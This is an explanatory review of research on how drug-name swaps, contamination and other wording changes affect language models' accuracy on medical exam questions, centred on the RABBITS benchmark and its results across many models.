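# How wording, drug names and training-data bias affect language models' answers to medical questions

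## What does it mean for a language model's medical knowledge to be brittle?

A large language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models, and the better ones answer most medical licensing exam questions correctly. A model's medical knowledge is brittle when its answers depend on medically irrelevant features of a question, such as which of two names for the same drug appears in it. Researchers test for brittleness by changing words in a question without changing its meaning or correct answer, which is called a lexical perturbation, and comparing the model's answers before and after.

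In an exam-style question, a 58-year-old man started lisinopril for high blood pressure three weeks ago and now has a persistent dry cough, with no fever and clear lungs. What is the most likely cause: (A) acid reflux, (B) bacterial pneumonia, (C) his new medicine or (D) asthma? The answer is C, since a dry cough is a well-known side effect of lisinopril and related drugs. Replacing "lisinopril" with "Zestril" doesn't change the patient, the drug or the correct answer. Lisinopril is the drug's generic name, the official non-proprietary name of its active ingredient, and Zestril is a brand name under which a company sells it.

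A reliable model picks C both times and gives it about the same probability. If the model cannot identify Zestril, a reliable answer states this instead of guessing at another drug. A model can be reliable in this sense without being right about everything. One that fails the question under both names lacks knowledge on this point but is not brittle. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, found that replacing generic names with brand names, such as lisinopril with Zestril, lowered models' accuracy by about four percentage points on average.

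### How a model learns, and how it picks an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In pre-training, the first and longest stage of learning, the model takes passages from its pre-training corpus and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The largest models repeat this across trillions of tokens. No one enters a table of drugs and side effects, so the model's knowledge that lisinopril can cause a cough consists of whatever in its parameters makes "cough" a likely continuation of text that mentions lisinopril. The brand name "Zestril" is made up of different tokens, and the model has to learn from other text that it refers to the same drug.

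In a multiple-choice question, the model produces a score for each option, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If option *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / (exp(*z*_A) + exp(*z*_B) + exp(*z*_C) + exp(*z*_D)).

Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, a study of how models process drug names, compute answer probabilities this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lisinopril question gives the four options scores of 1.0, 0.5, 2.0 and 0. The right answer, C, then has a probability of 58%, and acid reflux comes second with 21%. If the word "Zestril" lowers the score of C to 0.9 and leaves the other scores unchanged, C falls to 31%, acid reflux rises to 35%, and the model picks acid reflux. An exam mark would show only that a right answer became wrong, whereas the probabilities also show that C kept much of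 its support.

A change of name can lower the score because pre-training rewards a model for predicting words in the contexts where they occur, and nothing guarantees that what it learns in one context will carry over to another. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (2020) tested this on RoBERTa, a small model of the time, which first memorized statements of the form "S was born in O" and then had to complete the same facts in other wordings. It completed them correctly 32% of the time when they were phrased as questions, and between 3% and 13% of the time when the sentence contained a parenthesis or a distracting word. Less carried over between two wordings when the model's internal representations of them were further apart (a correlation of −0.68). The same network without pre-training did much worse on new wordings.

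*Physics of Language Models* (2023) distinguishes memorizing a sentence from being able to extract the fact in it. In its experiments, a model pre-trained on a set of biographies could answer questions about some of the people if the pre-training text also contained questions and answers about the others. If the questions and answers came only in a later round of training, the model generally could not do this unless the researchers had first augmented the biographies.

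Both of those studies changed the sentence around a name. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, changed only the name. They took people, places and works with more than one name in Wikipedia and asked 13 models the same factual question using each name. One of the models, Pythia-12B, gave the right occupation for David Guetta but the wrong one for Jack Back, his pseudonym. It also gave the wrong sport for José García Castro but the right one for his nickname, Pepillo II, so the official name doesn't always work best. Aliases and abbreviations did a good deal more harm than changes of spelling or punctuation, which did little. None of the questions was medical, but a drug's brand name is also an alias.

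### MedQA and MedMCQA

Most of the experiments on drug names use two collections of exam questions. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced one of them, MedQA, a set of questions from real and practice licensing exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The American part has 12,723 questions, of which 1,273 form the test set. The researchers randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four, so blind guessing scores 25%. Some questions ask for a single piece of knowledge, while others describe a patient's history, medicines and test results at length and ask for a diagnosis or a treatment. The average question is 117 tokens long.

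In 2020, the best system Jin and colleagues tried scored 36.7% on the American questions. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* later reported 86.2% for MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, and 91.0% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

MedMCQA is bigger and its questions are far shorter. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) draws 193,155 questions in 21 subjects from the entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India and from practice tests for them. The questions average about 13 tokens. In a sample that the researchers sorted by hand, 22% of the answers were drug names. In a question that short, the drug name may be nearly all a model has to go on, whereas a long MedQA case often supplies other clues. One MedQA question, reprinted in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), mentions that a patient takes atenolol, lisinopril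 and atorvastatin and then asks what explains a heart murmur. A model could probably answer it without recognising any of the three drugs.

High marks on either set are little evidence that a model knows brand names, because the examiners rarely use them. Gallifant and colleagues could replace a generic name with a brand name 1,442 times in the questions they kept for their test, but a brand name with a generic one only 29 times.

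### What a drug is called

A drug has three kinds of name, as Global Health NOW's *Why Do Prescription Drugs Have Such Crazy Names?* explains. The chemical name, such as 2-(4-isobutylphenyl) propionic acid, describes the molecule under the rules of an international chemists' union. The generic name of that substance is ibuprofen, and one of its brand names is Advil.

Generic drug names go through a World Health Organization (WHO) programme, which requires part of the name, the affix, to mark the class of drug. For example, -profen, in ibuprofen and ketoprofen, marks a family of anti-inflammatory painkillers; -cillin marks antibiotics related to penicillin; and -pril marks the family of blood-pressure medicines that includes lisinopril. The rest of the name, such as ibu- or ampi-, is the stem and is particular to one drug. (The WHO uses "stem" for the part that marks the class.) The American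 Medical Association's list contains 655 affixes. Pharmacists and language models can often identify the class of an unfamiliar drug from its ending.

Companies choose brand names differently. They want a short name they can register as a trademark, and regulators reject names that promise too much or resemble an existing name too closely. Many brand names, like Xeljanz, have no meaning. Replacing lisinopril with Zestril therefore substitutes an alias and also removes the -pril ending. A brand name can also refer to more than one substance. In India, four companies sell four different active ingredients under the name Medzole.

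Swapping drug names on a large scale requires a record of which names refer to the same drug. For drugs sold in the United States, that record is RxNorm, a vocabulary that the National Library of Medicine maintains so that hospital and pharmacy computers can exchange drug information. According to the library's *RxNorm Overview*, RxNorm groups the different names that sources use for the same product, gives the group a single identifier, and builds a standard name from the ingredient, strength and dose form, such as "Naproxen 250 MG Oral Tablet". A branded product has its brand name in brackets at the end. A link labelled "has_tradename" connects the generic 325 mg acetaminophen tablet to the one sold as Tylenol.

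From these links Gallifant and colleagues extracted 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names, or about three brand names per generic. A link alone isn't enough for a fair test, because swapping the names could also change the medicine, for example if Tylenol Cold Relief replaced plain acetaminophen.

### Missing facts, unreached facts and false associations

A wrong answer to the Zestril question can come about in several ways, and the mark is the same for all of them.

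The model may simply lack the fact, having learned nothing that connects this drug with coughing under any name. Small models lack many facts about drugs, even when their answers sound informed. *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026), an account of Mo and colleagues' work by Ai2, which builds the open Olmo models, reports that for 51–59% of the drugs tested, Olmo 3 7B responded to the real name almost as it did to a made-up one.

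A model may also have learned a fact but fail to use it when a question is worded a certain way. Gallifant and colleagues asked models directly which brand name goes with which generic name. The larger models matched over 97% of the pairs, but most of them still lost accuracy when the same brand names appeared in exam questions.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a general test for this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it when given the original passage up to the point where the fact appears. They count it as known only if the model also answers four questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions (from the band to the venue of its first concert, and from the venue to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12%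 even when they could reason in writing first. Some of that gap comes from the definitions, since a model has to succeed on only one of two prompts for a fact to count as stored, but on all four questions for it to count as known.

Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in 104 statistical comparisons between phrasings close to the source and more natural ones. Models recalled facts less well when asked in the reverse direction or about an obscure subject. Ordinary rephrasing may therefore be a minor problem for strong models, at least on encyclopedic facts. Swapping a name is a harsher change because it removes the word that the model associates with the fact.

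A model can also learn something wrong or lopsided. Mo and colleagues found models that gave one drug the properties of another with the same affix, such as the antibiotic ending -cillin. The same kind of error arises when the training text mentions a disease mostly in connection with one group of people and the model exaggerates the link. Such a model may answer the same way however the question is worded, so it can pass a test of brittleness and still be wrong.

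The right fix depends on the cause of the error. A missing fact requires more or better training text, while a fact that the model has stored but cannot retrieve needs better ways of eliciting it. If the model has learned a false association, more text of the same kind may only strengthen it. One pair of questions is not enough to tell these causes apart. A model that had none of the facts and guessed at random among four options would be right under one name and wrong under the other on 37.5% of questions (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), which would look like a failure to retrieve stored facts.

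### Accuracy and consistency

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. Consistency is whether it gives the same answer when the wording changes. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with generic names and then the same 100 with brand names, with these results:

| | Right with brand name | Wrong with brand name |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with generic name** | 68 | 12 |
| **Wrong with generic name** | 12 | 8 |

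Suppose a model answers 100 questions, then answers changed versions of them, and scores 80% both times. The accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the original questions minus accuracy on the changed ones, is zero, so the two scores alone would make the model look robust. But 12 right answers turned wrong and 12 wrong ones turned right. Suppose also that in 3 of the 8 cases where the model was wrong both times, it moved from one wrong option to another. The flip rate, the share of questions on which the answer changes at all, is then 27%. Nishida and colleagues count only changes between right and wrong, which would give 24%.

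The accuracy drop can never exceed the flip rate, and it can be far smaller, because answers that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong, while the flip rate counts both. This offsetting doesn't help a patient who asks a single question using a single drug name. A low flip rate isn't enough to show reliable knowledge either, since a model that always chose option A would never flip if the options stayed in the same order. Some flips also have nothing to do with the wording, because many models pick their words partly at random and may change their answer when asked the identical question twice. Statistical tests are needed to separate these flips from the rest.

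### Who meets these failures

Gallifant and colleagues point out that patients commonly use brand names and are less likely than professionals to notice a mistake. Many patients now ask chatbots their questions. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) report the results of a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*. They found that 34% use chatbots for health or medical reasons, and 22% use them for information about treatments.

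Doctors' and nurses' notes also differ from exam language because they are full of shorthand, such as HCTZ for hydrochlorothiazide, a common blood-pressure drug. Nishida and colleagues did not include clinical notes in their questions, but initialisms were one of the hardest kinds of name for the models they tested.

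## How much accuracy is lost when a generic drug name is replaced by a brand name?

Gallifant and colleagues found the average drop of four percentage points using RABBITS (Robust Assessment of Biomedical Benchmarks Involving drug Term Substitutions), a test they built in 2024 by swapping drug names in existing exam questions. They gave 23 models the same 726 questions twice, once with generic names and once with brand names. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's newest model, lost 2.9 points. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, fell from 76.6% to 69.7%. Two versions of the smaller Llama-3-8B that developers had trained further on medical material lost 14 and 15 points.

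### Building the test

A program can swap drug names with find and replace, but some of the resulting questions make no medical sense. Much of the work on RABBITS went into finding and removing these questions.

The researchers started from the 2,271 generic names and 6,961 brand names they had taken from RxNorm. Some brand names are also ordinary English words, such as "today" and "perform". A program that searched for them would put a drug into the sentence "She came to the clinic today". Removing such names left 581 generics and 4,297 brands. The researchers then ran the program on the exam questions, and two physicians on the team read the results. The errors they found most often were these:

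- A single-ingredient brand replaced part of a combination product. For example, the antibiotic trimethoprim/sulfamethoxazole became "proloprim/sulfamethoxazole", which is half brand name and half generic.
- In the other direction, the program replaced the brand name of a combination product with the generic name of only one ingredient.
- The brand was for the wrong form of the drug, such as a skin cream in a question about a patient receiving the drug through a vein.
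- The brand was a veterinary product.
- The "drug" was also something found in the body or in food, such as insulin, calcium or caffeine. A question about a patient's calcium level usually isn't about a medicine.

The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each brand's main ingredient was the paired generic and whether the product was mainly for humans, and removed 1,247 brands as a result. A second language-model system then listed brand names for each remaining generic, and a physician chose one for each, producing 525 pairs. (*When helpfulness backfires*, a later study that reused the list, gives the number as 550.) The researchers ran the program again with these pairs, and the two physicians removed any questions that were still ambiguous or inconsistent.

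The team kept 378 of 1,271 MedQA questions and 348 of 4,180 MedMCQA questions. These contained 816 and 626 replaced names respectively, or about two per question. The team had also tried three other sets of questions, but two contained too few drug names and the third overlapped with MedQA.

Using GPT-4o as a filter may have made the test slightly easier for GPT-4o. If it failed to recognise a genuine brand name, that name was likely to be removed from the list and so not appear in the exam questions.

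Gallifant and colleagues also do not report how doctors would score on the swapped questions. A doctor who had never come across a particular brand name would lose marks too. The drop in accuracy measures how much harder the new names make the questions for a model, whether because it can't match a brand name to its generic or because it can but still answers incorrectly.

### Results by model

The table gives the results for 12 of the 23 models. A number such as 70B in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters. Each overall score is the average of the model's scores on the two sets of questions, and the drops are in percentage points.

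| Model | Score with generic names | Score with brand names | Overall drop | Drop on MedMCQA | Drop on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 89.4% | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 87.4% | 2.9 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 87.6% | 84.9% | 2.7 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.1% | 81.6% | 4.5 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.6% | 69.7% | 6.9 | 11.5 | 2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
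| Qwen2-72B | 76.6% | 72.8% | 3.8 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.3% | 54.4% | 6.8 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 70.9% | 64.6% | 6.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0% | 48.5% | 6.6 | 8.6 | 4.5 |
| Phi-3-medium | 65.4% | 56.9% | 8.6 | 12.1 | 5.0 |
| Command R+ | 60.9% | 52.9% | 8.0 | 12.4 | 3.7 |

GPT-4o answered 21 fewer of the 726 questions correctly when brand names replaced generic names. Llama-3-70B answered 49 fewer correctly, 40 of them in MedMCQA. These are net changes, and the researchers report only accuracy, so the number of individual answers that changed is unknown.

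Every open model with at least seven billion parameters was less accurate with brand names than with generic names. Across the 23 models, accuracy fell by an average of 5.4 points on MedMCQA and 2.4 points on MedQA. One likely reason for the larger drop on MedMCQA is that its short questions contain few clues besides the drug name.

Gallifant and colleagues conclude that larger open models are more sensitive to the swap, but their figures only weakly support this. Llama-3-70B lost slightly more accuracy than Llama-3-8B, but Qwen2-72B lost much less than Qwen2-7B. Small models also have fewer points to lose, because they score closer to the 25% expected from guessing. Dividing each model's drop by its original margin over guessing gives a fairer comparison. On this measure, the larger model lost a smaller share of its margin in all three families. Llama-3-70B lost 13% and Llama-3-8B lost 17%,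 Qwen2-72B lost 7% and Qwen2-7B lost 19%, and Mixtral-8x22B lost 14% and Mistral-7B lost 22%.

### Scores that look wrong

GPT-3.5's scores are hard to believe. It scored 97.3% with generic names and 96.9% with brand names, the best result in the study, while GPT-4, a newer and stronger model, scored 92.0% and 89.4%. In a comparison of much newer models on the full MedQA test, described in heise online's *Medicine*, Gemini scored 97.4%, GPT-5.2 94.2% and Claude 90.2%. GPT-3.5 is very unlikely to be as good at answering medical questions as the best of these models.

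Gemini 1.5 Flash has the same problem. It scored 97.3% with generic names, almost ten percentage points more than Gemini 1.5 Pro, the larger model in the same series. A fault in the prompts or scoring could explain both results. If the prompts gave away the answers, for example, a model could answer correctly while making little use of the drug names, so a tiny drop in accuracy with brand names would not show that it was robust.

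Gemini 1 Pro's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 73.4%, or 29 more correct answers, when brand names replaced generic ones. Brand names seem unlikely to help a model that much. Google's safety filters stopped the researchers from collecting Gemini's answers in a separate test of drug names. The filters may also have interfered with some of the exam answers, but this is a guess. The preprint does not explain either anomaly.

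The anomalies remain in the team's later releases. Its leaderboard on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and test results, repeats the figures for GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1 Pro. In the abstract of the version published in November 2024, Gallifant and colleagues still describe "a consistent performance drop ranging from 1-10%", although two models in the preprint improved and two others lost less than a point.

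The main finding holds despite these problems, which if anything make the effect look smaller than it is. The average drop is 3.9 points across all 23 models, and 5.3 points without GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1 Pro and three small models that scored close to chance.

### Do the models know the brand names?

The larger models correctly matched over 97% of the brand and generic names in a multiple-choice test, so Gallifant and colleagues doubt that the drop occurs because the models do not know some of the brand names. They suggest that the exam scores may come from memorization instead of reasoning.

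A model that recognises 97% of the names would still fail to recognise at least one in 5.9% of questions, because the average question contains two replaced names and the chance of recognising both is 0.97 × 0.97, or 94.1%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by less than 5.9 percentage points.

GPT-4o scored 90.4% with generic names. If unfamiliar names left it guessing among four options on 5.9% of questions, it would lose 0.059 × (90.4 − 25), or 3.9 points. Its actual drop was 2.9 points, so unfamiliar names could account for all of it. For Llama-3-70B, the same calculation gives a loss of 3.0 points, less than half of its actual 6.9-point drop.

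The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Every question has exactly two replaced names, and they belong to different drugs. Some questions have only one, and others repeat the same name, which would lower the estimate.
- A failure on one name does not make a failure on the other more likely. If the unfamiliar names tend to occur together, fewer questions contain one.
- The model fails on 3% of names in exam questions, as it does in the matching test. The real rate could easily be higher. Picking a name from a short list is easier than recalling what it means in the middle of a case, and some correct matches are lucky guesses. With four options, a score of 97% would mean that the model really knew about 96% of the names, and about 8% of questions would then contain an unfamiliar one.
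- An unfamiliar name leaves the model guessing. In practice it can often use the rest of the question.

A study of newer drugs provides some evidence on the last of these assumptions. In *TxAgent*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) replaced the drug names in 626 questions with descriptions of what the drugs do. GPT-4o identified the drug from its description in only 55.8% of cases but chose the right answer in 85.9%. The descriptions contain useful information that a brand name lacks, so these figures don't apply directly to brand names, but they show that a model can often answer a question about a drug without identifying it.

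Llama-3-70B lost 11.5 points on MedMCQA, more than unfamiliar names alone can explain if the matching test is a good guide to how reliably models recognise brand names. With an average of 1.8 replaced names per question, a 3% failure rate per name would affect only 5.3% of the questions, so the model would lose at most 5.3 points even if it got all of them wrong. For unfamiliar names to explain the whole loss, the failure rate would have to be at least 6.6% per name. Either Llama-3-70B recognises brand names less reliably in exam questions than in the matching test, or something else about the swap lowers its accuracy.

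In *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation, Profiling*, a language model that helps people search drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) correctly identified 2,037 of 2,141 brand names, or 95.1%. A rate that high would not be surprising, since the model only had to spot the name in a user's request and search for it, which in most cases did not require knowing the drug's generic name.

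A more direct check would be to compare the two tests name by name. If a model mostly lost the questions whose brand names it had failed to match, unfamiliar names would be the main cause. If it lost just as many questions whose names it had matched correctly, the problem would be that it failed to use what it knew about the names. Gallifant and colleagues report the tests separately, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

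### Had the models seen the questions before?

The researchers attribute the lost accuracy to contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training text. A model trained many times on an exam question and its answer may produce the answer from memory. Changing the drug name makes the question less like the memorized one, so the model has to work out the answer.

The researchers searched Dolma, an open training corpus of 3.1 trillion tokens, for eight-token sequences from each exam question to check whether the questions had leaked into training data. They report that 99.2% of the MedQA test questions overlap with Dolma, compared with 34.1% of the MedMCQA questions.

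The drop on MedQA was less than half as large as on MedMCQA, even though nearly every MedQA question overlaps with Dolma and two-thirds of MedMCQA questions do not. If memorized questions caused the drop, one would expect it to be larger on MedQA. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that contamination explains the smaller drop too. It could, because a model that has memorized a long case may still recognise it after two words have changed. But then contamination is keeping the MedQA scores up, and something else must be causing most of the loss on MedMCQA. If contamination can explain both a large drop and a small one, comparing the two sets can't test whether it is the cause.

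The overlap figures may reflect the length of the questions more than contamination. The average MedQA question has 117 tokens and so contains 110 eight-token sequences, while the average MedMCQA question has 13 tokens and contains only six. Medical writing is full of stock phrases, such as "presents to the emergency department with a three-day history of", and a long question is much more likely to contain one that also appears somewhere in three trillion tokens.

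A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose one matching sequence is enough for a question to count as overlapping, and every sequence has the same independent chance of matching. If 34.1% of six-sequence questions overlap, that chance is 6.7%, and 99.9% of questions with 110 sequences would overlap. Neighbouring sequences share most of their tokens, so they are not really independent, but the difference in length could still produce most of the gap between the two sets, even if both had equally many complete questions in Dolma.

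Gallifant and colleagues also tested OLMo-1.7-7B, whose training text they knew because it was trained only on Dolma. When brand names replaced generic ones, its MedQA score did not drop from 31.2%, while its MedMCQA score fell from 40.9% to 37.9%. The researchers see this as support for the idea that contamination protects MedQA scores. But 31.2% is only six points better than guessing. If OLMo had memorized the MedQA questions and answers, it should have scored far higher, and a model so close to chance has very little accuracy to lose. The MedMCQA drop amounts to about ten questions.

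The medically trained Llama models are better evidence that memorization plays some part. In June 2024, three of them led a public ranking of medical models, ahead of GPT-4. All three were versions of Llama-3 that had been fine-tuned, or trained further, on medical material. The best 8B version scored 85% on the RABBITS questions with generic names, against 60% for the original Llama-3-8B. With brand names it scored 70%, against 54%. Fine-tuning therefore added 25 points on the familiar generic-name questions but only 16 on the brand-name ones. Switching to brand names lowered the other 8B version's score from 80% to 66% and the 70B version's from 75% to 66%.

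Part of the improvement therefore depended on the original wording. The developers may have trained the models on the test itself or on very similar questions, but the training material may also have used generic names almost throughout. Gallifant and colleagues suggest that a large drop may help identify models that developers have fitted too closely to the exams. More than half of the improvement remained after the swap, so it probably didn't come only from memorizing the exact questions.

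Contamination can raise scores on medical questions. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* found signs of it in 25% of one test's questions for MedGemma-27B and 12% for Llama-3.3-70B. On 200 questions without such signs, both models were noticeably less accurate, although the quality of their written reasoning hardly changed. The study did not swap drug names, so it does not show that memorized questions cause the loss of accuracy on brand names.

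A useful next step for RABBITS would be to compare the accuracy drop on MedMCQA questions that overlap with Dolma to the drop on those that do not. The two groups are similar in length and style, so a larger drop on the overlapping questions would support contamination as the cause. However, Dolma would only be a stand-in for most of the models' training data, because their developers have not published what they trained on. Brand names are also much rarer than generic names in the open corpora the researchers searched, which could cause a drop without any contamination.

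### Later tests

Gao and colleagues also ran a name-swap test on questions that models were unlikely to have seen. They used language models to help write 3,168 multiple-choice questions from FDA labels for drugs approved in 2024, and human experts checked the questions. The researchers then made one version with brand names throughout and another with generic names.

GPT-4o scored 77.3% with generic names and about 70% with brand names. The brand-name score is calculated from the reported variance of 9.96 across its scores on the original, brand and generic versions. The gap of about seven points is more than twice GPT-4o's drop on RABBITS, even though some of the questions contained no drug name and stayed the same in both versions.

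The questions were new, so memorized exam questions are unlikely to explain the gap. Unfamiliar drug names are a much more likely cause. GPT-4o may have had little information about a drug approved in 2024 under either name, but the affix in the generic name can still reveal the drug's class. The gap may therefore be larger for new drugs than for those in use for decades.

The brand-name questions were sound and answerable. Gao and colleagues' system, a small language model that looks up drugs in FDA labels and other databases, scored 93.6% with brand names and 93.7% with generic names. WattTool-8B, another system with access to the same databases, did better with brand names (40.2%) than with generic names (31.5%), but it gave no valid answer to more than half of the original questions, so its scores are little evidence of how drug names affect accuracy.

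After their work on RABBITS, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o on cancer drugs in *Reliability of large language model knowledge across brand and generic cancer drug names*. The models matched between 84% and 97% of brand and generic names. On 1,000 questions about which drugs interact dangerously, the choice of name made no significant difference. This does not show that the models were robust, because all three scored below 26% on questions with four options, about what guessing would produce, and a model that is guessing will do equally badly under any name.

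The same study included 2,438 questions about patients on immunotherapy who had developed a new symptom. The models had to rate, from 1 to 4, how likely it was that the treatment had caused the symptom. Their average ratings were between 3.1 and 3.9 and hardly changed when the brand name replaced the generic one. This result is more encouraging, but a model could give high ratings just by treating most new symptoms in such patients as side effects.

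The name also affected how the models described the drugs. When GPT-3.5 had to assign words to the two names of the same drug, its odds of calling the drug effective were 1.43 times as high for the brand name, and its odds of calling it free of side effects were 1.76 times as high. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o mostly showed no significant preference. When the models instead wrote freely about each drug, all three were more positive about the generic name. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 2 (positive), GPT-3.5's descriptions averaged 0.95 for generic names and 0.67 for brand names. Both names refer to the same active ingredient, so neither difference has a medical basis.

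There is much less evidence on the models of 2025 and 2026. Gallifant and colleagues kept the swapped questions private to keep them out of training data, and planned to test new models through their leaderboard, but the results there are from 2024. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026) describes a single relevant mistake by a newer model, which is too little to show how often such mistakes happen. GPT-5 was asked whether the FDA's list of approved drug products includes Prednisone Intensol as a brand of prednisone, and it wrongly answered no without looking it up. The brand name contains the generic name, so GPT-5 may have recognised the drug and been wrong only about the list.

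Newer models have broader drug knowledge and score higher on exams, and the strongest models mostly lost the least accuracy on RABBITS. Today's models therefore probably lose less accuracy on average, at least for well-known drugs. The results for newly approved drugs suggest that the problem could last longer for them, because a model that answers without looking things up will always have little training data about the latest drugs.

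### Brand names in the models' own answers

When models recommend a drug themselves, they use brand names more often with patients than with doctors. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for advice about 19 mental health cases. The models ranged from GPT-3.5 to 2026 releases such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each case came in three versions: a clinician's notes about a patient, a relative's description, and a message from the person affected. The researchers searched the 35,055 answers for three drugs and their best-known brand names.

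The table shows how often an answer that named the drug used its brand name, either alone or together with the generic name.

| Drug (brand name) | Answers to clinicians | Answers to relatives | Answers to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |

Sertraline's brand name was about twice as common in answers to patients as in answers to clinicians, and aripiprazole's was nearly three times as common. Among answers that mentioned lisdexamfetamine, a third of those to patients and relatives used only the brand name, Vyvanse.

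The clinicians' notes used medical shorthand and always named the diagnosis when there was one. The patients' messages were informal, contained spelling mistakes and named the diagnosis in only seven of the 17 cases that had one. The models may therefore have been responding to the style of the message or the missing diagnosis as well as to who was writing. Flathers and colleagues also cannot tell whether the models are adopting everyday language for ordinary readers or repeating the effects of drug marketing in their training text. They worry that either way a model ends up promoting one manufacturer's product.

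An answer that gives both names probably doesn't make later answers less accurate, and may even help, because the generic name is already in the conversation when the patient asks a follow-up question. The risk is greater when the answer gives only the brand name. A patient who learns the name Vyvanse from a chatbot and later asks about its side effects in a new conversation will probably use that name, and the model must then connect it to lisdexamfetamine without help. This should be easy for a drug as widely known as Vyvanse. Giving only the brand name could cause more trouble with a new or rarely used drug, but Flathers and colleagues counted brand names for only these three drugs, all common.

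## How much do other changes of wording matter?

The strongest models of late 2026 diagnose common conditions about equally well whether a patient's history is written in textbook prose, in dialect or in anxious, repetitive sentences. Xia (2026), in *Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis*, found that such rewriting changed the accuracy of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon by at most 1.2 percentage points. Wording affects older and smaller models more. Replacing medical terms with everyday words lowered their accuracy by one or two points on average, and an emotional tone lowered it by more than ten points for some of them when they were asked how much care a patient needed.

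### Typing errors

Typing errors such as "diabetees" leave the meaning clear, and language models mostly handle them well. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a 2024 test in which GPT-4 scored 0.84 out of 1 on biomedical questions both before and after three character edits. Medical language models from before 2023, such as BioBERT, had done much worse after slight changes to their input.

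Typing errors do more harm when a system has to look up the misspelt word. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) describes a system that answers questions from tables of clinical trial results. Typing errors in a clinical term lowered its accuracy by 5.9 points, probably because a misspelt term matches nothing in the table. Lower case, abbreviations and brand names changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +1.3 points.

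Typing errors can also affect advice. In *The Medium is the Message* (June 2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues altered about 200 patient messages in nine ways, including typing errors, extra spaces and changes of tone or gender. They gave the messages to GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med. Each model answered yes or no to whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether they should come in for a visit, and whether they should have a test or referral. Advice on managing at home shifted at a rate of 7.0% after typing errors and 6.4% after extra spaces.

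In the paper's table, the study's average of 7–9% is the rate at which advice about staying at home changed. The university's own account, MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, presents it as a rise in advice to stay at home. The table lists changes towards less care separately, and for typing errors that figure is only 1.0%, too small to rule out chance.

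### Synonyms and everyday words

A synonym swap replaces one professional term with another, such as "fever" with "pyrexia". Lay rewording uses everyday words instead, such as "womb cancer" for "uterine carcinosarcoma", and often loses some precision. Uterine carcinosarcoma, for example, is only one rare kind of womb cancer.

In June 2026, Alkaeed tested how synonym swaps and restructured sentences affected two general models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) and three medical ones (BioLlama3, ClinicalBERT and BioBERT) on 100 MedMCQA questions. Synonym swaps lowered the models' scores by 2 to 5 points, and restructured sentences lowered them by 2 to 8. Two of the four scores measured how closely a model's response resembled a reference answer, and the others measured how often it gave a valid response and followed formatting instructions. None measured the share of questions answered correctly, although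 Alkaeed describes the drop as a loss of accuracy in the conclusion.

Medical training gave no clear protection. General and medical models lost similar amounts after synonym swaps. When the sentences changed, one of the similarity scores fell by 2 to 3 points for the general models and by 4.5 to 8 for the medical ones. Some of the losses may come from bad synonyms. One of Alkaeed's examples replaces "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body, with "stethoscope".

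Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, measured the effect of everyday words on accuracy itself. Their July study used 100 items from each of three collections:

- MedQA, the licensing exam questions.
- PubMedQA, which supplies a passage from a research paper and asks a question with the answer yes, no or maybe.
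- Tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, which the model has to classify as favourable, hostile or neutral.

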